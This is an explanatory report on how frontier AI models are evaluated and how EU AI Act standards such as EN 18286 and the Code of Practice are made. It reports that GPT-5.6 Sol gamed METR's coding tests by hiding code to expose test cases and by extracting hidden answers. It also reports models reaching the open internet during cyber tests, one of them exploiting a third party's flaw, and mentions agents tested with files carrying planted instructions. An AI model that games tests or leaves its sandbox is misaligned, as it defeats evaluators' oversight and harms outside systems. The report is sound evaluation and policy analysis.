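Such a tool can search many situations with little effort, but its scores depend on which situations the researchers ask it to explore. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used about 250 starting instructions, a set they described as fairly arbitrary. They considered the absolute scores meaningless and looked only for clear differences between models.

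Benchmarks give every model the same questions. DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, measures how models handle chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a weapon-maker. Scale developed it with the US government's centre for AI standards at NIST, now called CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark has 600 questions, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The models answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use.

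Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the underlying skill. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes as they could an open one, so they have to trust whoever runs it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to disclose enough for readers to understand and trust a result. It is open about a test's purpose and method but withholds details that could help an attacker or leak into training data.

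### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic found no OpenAI or Anthropic model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including for bomb recipes and advice on planning attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

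OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to persuade them not to, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. Whether the Claude models did better on that test depends on how much worse a wrong answer is considered than no answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on that.

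Neither company claimed that its figures allowed a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its test software around Claude. The software passed tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. It also did not carry a model's hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next, which could particularly hurt models that rely on it. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to these technical handicaps.

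OpenAI's tests had a bias in the other direction. For one test, OpenAI's testers searched for conversations that made its own models break their instructions, then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude may have had different weaknesses that nobody had looked for, so its high score on that test is weak evidence that it was more robust.

Automatic grading caused further errors. In one example, a landlord asked how to keep prospective tenants from noticing discrimination against disabled people. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which advised the landlord to use lawful criteria such as credit history. After reading many such transcripts, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that jailbreak test.

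The companies drew somewhat different lessons. OpenAI wanted more standardised test software and thought public institutes could help provide it. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its work because they take so much organising, and saw the open release of test materials as easier to scale. The two suggestions complement each other, since a released test is more useful to another laboratory if it runs on software the laboratory already has.

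### The institutes' joint test of agents

Public institutes have tried to find such problems by running tests together. Their network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All the members except the United States took part in its third joint exercise, on AI agents, which produced first results in July 2025 and a full report in January 2026. The institutes focused more on the testing method than on the models, and they withheld the models' names.

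Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used Moonshot to run about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on two agents. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as obtaining a false passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the judgments.

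The highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99 per cent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* suggests that models may be less safe when they act than when they talk, but cautions that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

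The definition of a pass also affected these figures. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of tasks that an agent could fail by leaking a password, refusing harmless work or being unable to operate the tools. An unskilled agent could therefore look less safe than a skilled one that was equally willing to do harm. The institutes recommended that human reviewers record more than pass or fail so that evaluators can tell safety problems from lack of skill.

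The judging models also introduced error. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the reviewers. Errors of that size could hide a gap of ten percentage points between two agents, or make one appear where none exists.

In the second half, on cyberattacks, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran the tests. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the virtual machines turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so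 a broken test may have caused some of the failures.

Using a single temperature for every model would therefore have been uniform but not entirely fair. Under the network's July 2026 guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way. They may adapt the prompt and settings to each model to measure the most it can do, but they should record each change and its effect. The guidance covers automated tests of what models know and can do, which are some of the easier measurements to standardise. It leaves out agents, jailbreak testing and studies of how much a model helps real people. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

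### One model, several scores

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in one out of five attempts. With a single attempt, its expected score is 20 per cent. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so its expected score rises to 89 per cent. The single-attempt score better reflects the danger if a failed attack would alert the victim, while the ten-attempt score is more realistic if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

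How evaluators count cheating has a similar effect. Suppose that in 100 runs a model solves 40 tasks honestly, fails 40 and gets the right result in 20 by cheating. Its score is 40 per cent if they count cheating as failure, 60 per cent if they count it as success and 50 per cent if they leave those runs out.

METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR reports such results as a "50% time horizon". A horizon of ten hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a human ten hours.

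METR (2026) counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task had ruled out. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software.

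| Treatment of cheating | Score in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | 60% | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The gap is wide because the set has few very long tasks, and much of the estimate depends on them. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of these tasks.

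METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, which probably understates what a model could do if it had to work honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it never wrote. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in capabilities. A standard that set a threshold in hours would need a rule for counting cheating, because the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on how cheating is counted.

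### Testing before release

Early testing gives a developer time to fix a problem before customers have the model. In Britain and the United States, public institutes have mostly gained access through voluntary agreements. The developer lets the institute use an unreleased model, often with some safeguards removed so testers can see what it can do without them. The institute runs its own tests, some of them secret, and reports its findings to the developer. The developer then decides whether to add protections, delay the model or release it as planned.

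The British and US institutes worked this way in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of its safeguards. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Participation is voluntary there too, so a developer can decline, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

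METR is a private non-profit, but its account of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows in unusual detail what such an agreement can contain. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and instructions for running it. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. OpenAI could still have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

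NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between developers and their outside evaluators. At the end of September, six large AI and chip companies promised the White House that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. More evaluators will probably get access as a result, but access alone does not make their tests informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from test results about situations other than the ones tested.

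### When a shared test environment fails

Few organisations can run demanding cyber tests on frontier models, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all hired Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 35 employees, to host such tests. In 2026, all four developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems during these tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed the cases to a single fault.

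The models had access to the public internet that they should not have had. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the machines online while the models were told they had no access. Irregular said that no model had escaped from an isolated environment, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which cited CNBC. If so, the environments were not isolated to begin with. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that in Meta's case, a model exploited a security flaw at a third party.

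Because the developers shared a contractor, one mistake affected four of them. The shared contractor could also have helped, because a warning from the first developer could have protected the rest. Anthropic flagged the problem first, and Irregular informed the developers in late July. The public learned of the cases one at a time over about seven weeks, with Google's last. In August, Irregular would not tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients.

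Developers can use the same test method without using the same contractor. If several firms ran the same test in separate environments, their results would remain comparable, and a configuration error at one firm would affect only that firm's tests. Developers would have to pay for the duplication, and there may not be enough specialists. A standard for test environments matters more as long as a few firms carry out most of the testing.

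Irregular is preparing a paper on how to isolate cyber tests. The institutes' July 2026 guidance leaves the configuration of technical sandboxes to other documents, including a NIST draft and a METR protocol. The 2026 cases suggest several requirements that a common standard would need.

A shared standard for test environments would need to make isolation the default and have someone test it from inside the environment before each series of runs, because a prompt that says the model is offline doesn't show that it is. The instructions should also match the real conditions, since a model told it is offline may treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. If a test needs internet access, the evaluator should list the permitted destinations and block the rest.

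Prevention can fail, so the standard would also have to cover detection. A system outside the model's control could monitor outgoing traffic and stop the run at the first connection to an unapproved address. The logs would have to survive long enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

The contract between developer and evaluator should make one party responsible for checking the network, because otherwise each can assume the other has done it. It should also set deadlines for warning the owners of affected systems, the evaluator's other clients and the authorities. Commercial confidentiality should not delay those warnings. Someone independent of both parties would need to check that the environment is isolated, because a contractor that certifies its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the fault.

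Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. In the institutes' exercise, Singapore used simulated tools so that no agent could send real money or messages, and accepted that the agents might behave differently with real tools. A standard could scale the precautions to the danger, with simulated tools for routine tests and live connections only where the evaluator can show that a simulation would miss the behaviour being tested.

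## How does a practice become a formal standard?

A practice becomes a formal European standard when experts turn it into written requirements and national standards bodies approve the text. A harmonised standard must also be requested by the European Commission, pass the Commission's review and be cited in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286, on quality management at firms that make high-risk AI systems, is the first standard for the AI Act to complete this procedure. It reached the Official Journal about a year after public comment on its draft, prEN 18286, and more than three years after the Commission's first request.

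### What the Commission requested

The European Commission opens the procedure with a standardisation request, which specifies the legal requirements for the standards bodies to cover. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first request on AI, M/593, in 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal then, and the Commission asked for standards on its key technical areas. In 2025 the Commission issued an amended version, M/613, to match the final law.

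The European Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law). All ten concern AI systems, and the standards in preparation are for high-risk ones. A robustness standard might specify how to test medical software on unusual cases, but it would not specify how OpenAI should measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

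Article 40 of the AI Act also provides for standardisation requests on the duties of general-purpose model providers, but there was no public sign of one by December 2026. In May 2026, the Commission was still directing these providers to the Code of Practice. Frontier developers therefore have no draft harmonised standard for their models, even though their duties have applied since August 2025.

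### Drafting in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. The committee's second working group, on "operational aspects", drafted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), with a secretariat at Danish Standards, according to the document's title page. The group's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in standardisation.

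EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work so that its AI systems meet the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting CVs would need a procedure for testing each update before release and a record of who approved it. The standard applies to every sector, so it leaves the technical limits for a particular product to other documents.

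Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft or vote. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven had registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. The officials explain what the law means and warn the experts about problems that could lead the Commission to reject a text later. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts together and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

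### Enquiry, approval and citation

Once a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies put it out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. *prEN 18286*, from the standards seller iTeh Standards, gives 30 October 2025 as the start of this stage. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 20 April 2026. Usually, the working group then revises the text, and the national members vote on the final version.

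iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the date when the approval stage closed. It is unclear whether the members held a formal vote, because CEN and CENELEC had by then decided that they could skip it after a positive enquiry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July. The British standards body announced the publication on 24 July in BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

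The European Commission then had to decide whether the published text was good enough to cite. It can hire outside consultants for such reviews but chose to use its own staff for the AI standards, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said its reviewers would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law without reinterpreting it, and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Any tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

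That last criterion fits awkwardly with a quality management standard, which is about how a firm works. The Commission nevertheless accepted EN 18286 and announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers of high-risk systems that apply the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management.

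The European Parliament or a Member State can object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### The delay and the faster procedure

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, but its review two months earlier found basic problems in the drafts, and the target moved to 2026. At the time, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so providers risked having to comply before they could see the standards.

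The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a package of exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

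Committee members objected that this speed undermined consensus. In standardisation, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. Drafters must try to resolve objections, but they do not need unanimity. Members who had worked on a draft for years could now find that a few colleagues had rewritten it, leaving them only one last chance to comment.

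The missing vote matters most when an objection is serious but comes from a minority. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that a testing requirement is too weak, and the draft passes anyway. Normally, the working group would consider the comment before members voted on the final text. Under the exceptional procedure, CEN and CENELEC would publish the weaker text first. If the Commission cited it, firms could rely on the weak requirement until a new version replaced it.

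CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that it had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC argued that it had to balance inclusiveness against the urgent need for standards.

The reply answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of weakened consensus. Anyone who takes part in an enquiry can read and criticise the draft, but criticism has less effect if the drafters may leave it for the next edition. The Commission's review remains a safeguard, though its officials check the text against the law and leave most technical choices to the standards bodies. But another year's delay would have left providers to interpret the Act by themselves, which is harder for small firms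 because they can afford less legal and technical advice than large ones.

Legislators later eased some of the time pressure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules so that standards and other support could be ready. The first of these rules now apply in December 2027, more than a year after the citation of EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted their measures before they could count on that extra time. Even the accelerated target of late 2026 would have missed the original deadline for providers.

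Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. It said in February 2026 that it was not planning any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

### Who takes part

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the public cannot see which interests the committee's members represent or read the minutes of its meetings, and that big technology companies prevail. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. It concerns the Commission's oversight rather than CEN and CENELEC themselves, because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

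CEN and CENELEC do not share working documents with outsiders, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what, or whom a speaker works for, without consent. The European Commission said that even its own officials could see only which national body had appointed an expert. A consultant appointed by the Irish standards body, for example, would appear as an Irish expert whether the client was a hospital or a large AI developer.

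This makes it hard to establish whether industry dominates. Corporate Europe Observatory counted members in January 2025 and concluded that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Both counts depend on how one classifies consultants and independents, and outsiders lack that information. Neither measures influence. An engineer whose employer pays for several days of drafting a month can shape a text more than a volunteer who attends an occasional meeting.

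The Commission also defended a large role for industry, arguing that technical specifications require specialised knowledge and that private firms are the main users of the finished standards. These reasons justify having many engineers on the committee, but they do not explain why the names of the engineers' employers should be confidential.

The four organisations that EU law recognises as representing wider interests all follow JTC 21, but to different degrees:

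- Small Business Standards convenes the working group that handles quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups.
- The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several technical groups.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

EU grants cover most of these organisations' costs. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums have to cover all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery, and AI is only a small part of that work. The Commission's evaluation of the system still found that long procedures, cost and a lack of specialist skills made it difficult to take part.

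The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness has tried to help by running workshops and publishing updates such as its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A small firm can learn from a newsletter that an enquiry has opened, but it still needs someone with the time to study the draft.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel examined this problem in a 2025 study of European AI standards that included 23 interviews. They found that start-ups and small firms had trouble sparing staff for committee work and expected high costs from applying the standards. They also considered the time between publication of the standards and the legal deadlines too short, a problem that the Digital Omnibus has since reduced. A sample of 23 can show what kinds of difficulty firms have, but is too small to show how common they are. Still, the findings agree with the Commission's evaluation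 of standardisation as a whole.

If small firms don't take part in a committee, it may write requirements that suit companies with a compliance department. Small Business Standards can object to these requirements, but this one association represents firms with very different products.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not fully satisfied with the Commission's answers. The Commission had argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that publishing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho replied that the EU's highest court had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal instruments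 the Commission had to require more openness.

On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. The Commission's commercial argument for withholding information is strongest for draft texts, since national bodies sell standards, and weaker for the names of experts' employers, since people don't buy standards to get those names.

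These problems would be harder to solve for frontier testing, because many of the experts work for developers or for evaluators that developers hire. Without these experts, a committee might write tests that do not work, but if it relied on them, it would need to disclose their interests.

### International standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Under an agreement with ISO, the European standards body CEN can adopt an international standard in full. The Commission generally prefers to use international standards where they fit the law, and firms that sell worldwide benefit if they can follow the same rules everywhere. ISO and IEC develop international AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42.

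Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether this reliance on ISO was a problem, given that small firms, academics and civil society have less representation there. The Commission (2025) replied that the standardisation request includes provisions on how European and international work should fit together, and that it had examined whether particular international standards matched the Act.

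ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the quality management standard for the AI Act, though it seemed an obvious candidate because it already covered how organisations manage AI. The European Commission found "foundational differences" between its concept of risk and the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and that harm may fall on people outside the organisation. For example, a lender might accept a small risk of discrimination lawsuits over its loan software as a business cost, but rejected applicants would bear the harm of the discrimination.

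In May 2024, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office signalled that the international standard matched the Act only in part. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The draft included notes for firms that already used ISO/IEC 42001, and annexes mapping its structure to that standard and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. A certified firm can reuse many of its procedures but still has to check them against EN 18286.

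ISO/IEC 42001 also has a limit unrelated to EU law. Auditors examine a company's management system and do not certify that its models are safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers can infer from it that Anthropic has an organised process for managing AI risks, but not how easily a jailbreak defeats Claude's safeguards. Two certified developers could follow equally orderly procedures and release models that pose very different risks.

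Management standards still have some use for frontier safety. If a company must record who approved a release and on what evidence, investigators can reconstruct the decision after an accident. But someone must also judge whether the evidence was good, which requires standards for the tests themselves.

### NIST and voluntary guidance

The US government leaves most formal standards to private organisations, and NIST supports them with research, measurements and guidance. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations on how to govern their AI work and identify, measure and manage its risks. Companies can follow it without certification, and NIST can revise it without a vote by national members.

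NIST has also tried to shorten the early stages of standardisation. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which its staff gather ideas from interested parties and write a first text. A standards organisation can then put that text through its own procedure, where its members still have to reach agreement.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works more directly on advanced models. It tests models and helps to write guidance on evaluation. In January 2026, NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, and in February CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents.

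This work addresses the problems of frontier models more directly than the current European requests do, but developers are generally free to ignore it. European standardisers could use its methods, but they would have to turn advice such as "consider several settings" into requirements that an authority can check.

### Why frontier testing is hard to standardise

EN 18286 covers quality management, which is easier to standardise than frontier evaluation. Companies have used formal quality management for decades, and its main steps do not change when a new model appears. Frontier tests can become obsolete within months. Suppose JTC 21 had put METR's coding tasks into a draft standard and sent it to enquiry alongside prEN 18286 in October 2025. By June 2026, four months before the Commission would have cited that standard, METR had too few long tasks to measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably.

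A newer set of tasks would solve this only temporarily, because experts also disagree about how to run and score the tests. METR's estimate for that model depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee could formally meet this requirement by choosing one way to count cheating. Every laboratory would then calculate its score the same way, but the score could still be a poor measure of what the model can do.

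Benchmarks that rely on secret questions, such as DualChem, are also difficult to turn into standards. A harmonised standard could not contain the questions, because the EU's highest court has held that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The standard could specify how an evaluator should write the questions, protect them and replace them once they leak, but authorities would then have to trust or inspect the evaluator.

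Some parts of testing are stable enough to standardise now. For any task, evaluators need to record how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how they treated cheating. Rules for isolating test environments and keeping logs would also remain useful when the tasks change. A committee could put these requirements in the standard and keep the current tasks in a separate list that experts update more often.

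Such a list would be faster to change but would bring back the question of who decides what is on it. If developers maintained it, they could choose tests that their own models pass. A public authority would need staff who understand and can access the latest models. The list would also need its own legal status, because the Commission reviews and cites a particular version of a standard and would not have reviewed changes made afterwards.

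Developers' results remain hard to compare until there is a formal standard, but adopting a harmonised standard too early could do more harm than a poor industry guideline. A developer can abandon a bad guideline as soon as someone finds a better test. Once a bad test is in a harmonised standard, a firm that passes it can claim the presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubts the result has to show why the test is not enough.

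## What legal weight do shared standards carry under the EU AI Act?

Under the AI Act, the binding rules for frontier developers are the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Approval by experts or officials does not make a shared standard binding, but a developer can use the standard as evidence that it has met those duties. Some standards are much stronger evidence than others. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities have to prove that it has still broken the law. If it uses only its own methods, it has to convince the European Commission that they are good enough. No harmonised standard for frontier models existed in December 2026, so most large developers relied on the Code of Practice, which carries less weight than a harmonised standard but more than a developer's own methods.

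### The routes to compliance

Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but only for the duties that a standard covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). For instance, a standard on protecting model files from theft would help a developer with its cybersecurity duty, but not with its duty to evaluate the model. Where the presumption applies, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission.

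Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay". The requests must cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, but they must cover the duties for models only "as applicable". That wording gives the Commission some room to decide whether a duty is ready for a standard. Its requests so far concern high-risk systems.

Common specifications, which the Commission can write itself under Article 41, create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission can adopt them only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. Without a request for standards on frontier models, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications for those models either.

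The Code of Practice gets its role from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which allow providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 56 instructs the AI Office to encourage such codes and provides for a public assessment of whether they are adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, gave the Code a positive assessment on 1 August 2025.

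This assessment probably does not give developers who follow the Code a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", and Articles 53 and 55 use the term for those standards and not for codes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET (2025)) and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) both describe the Code as offering the presumption. But the Code itself states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore accept that a developer had carried out every measure in the Code and still find that the developer's tests fell short of Article 55.

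Signing the Code still has practical advantages. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, so a signatory knows roughly what officials will ask. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Under Article 55(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

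| Route | What it proves | Who has to prove what | Open to frontier developers in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumed compliance with the duties it covers | The authority must disprove compliance | No, none exists for models |
| Common specifications | Presumed compliance with the duties they cover | The authority must disprove compliance; a provider that departs from them must show equivalence | No, the Commission has adopted none |
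| Code of Practice | That the provider uses a method the Commission considers adequate | The provider must show that it follows the Code; the Commission may still question the result | Yes |
| Other adequate means | Only what the provider's own evidence supports | The provider must show that its measures satisfy the law | Yes |

Under Article 53(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can also adopt rules on how providers measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, including training compute and energy use. Developers would then count operations in the same way, which would help an authority check whose models exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. This power does not cover tests of dangerous capabilities.

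### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. AI Frontiers names that chapter's chairs as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald, who worked with six vice-chairs. More than a thousand people and organisations from industry, universities and civil society commented on the Code over several rounds. The final text appeared ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

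This procedure was much faster than European standardisation. It also gave the developers less control than they have over the Frontier Model Forum's reports, since independent experts decided the wording. The chapter contains ten commitments:

1. Adopt a state-of-the-art safety and security framework and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model.
3. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
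4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
5. Put safety measures in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.
6. Protect the model from theft and tampering.
7. Report to the AI Office on the model and how the provider assessed its risks.
8. Assign responsibility for risks within the company and give the responsible staff enough resources.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
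10. Keep further records and publish summaries where the Code requires it.

The commitments to identify, analyse and judge risks form a cycle. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. Besides the four dangers described earlier, every signatory must look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET. The sources of risk a developer must consider include a model's capabilities, how it tends to behave and how much human oversight it will have.

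The Code requires more of its signatories than many company frameworks did when it came out. An AI Frontiers article, whose author had sent comments to the drafters, found that Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover manipulation and that Meta's left out loss of control. Most companies also only compared test scores with a capability threshold, whereas signatories must also estimate how likely a harm is and how serious it would be.

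Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. They must set measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they can't relax their standards shortly before a release, but the Code does not tell them where to set the tiers. AI Frontiers contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody has comparable failure data for frontier models, so there would be little evidence to support a similar figure. Two signatories may therefore follow the same procedure and release models with quite different levels of risk.

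#### What "state of the art" means

The Act and the Code both refer to the "state of the art" where a technical standard might set a fixed test. The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available for assessing and reducing systemic risk. A method that every developer uses can therefore be best practice but fall short of the state of the art if researchers have shown that a better one works.

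This wording keeps the legal duty current without an amendment each time a test becomes obsolete, but it also makes the duty less predictable. A developer cannot be certain that last year's method is still sufficient, and the Commission needs experts who can tell whether a newer one is ready for use. Publications from the Forum and the public institutes gain some legal relevance because developers and the Commission can both cite them as evidence of what good evaluators do.

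#### Who signed

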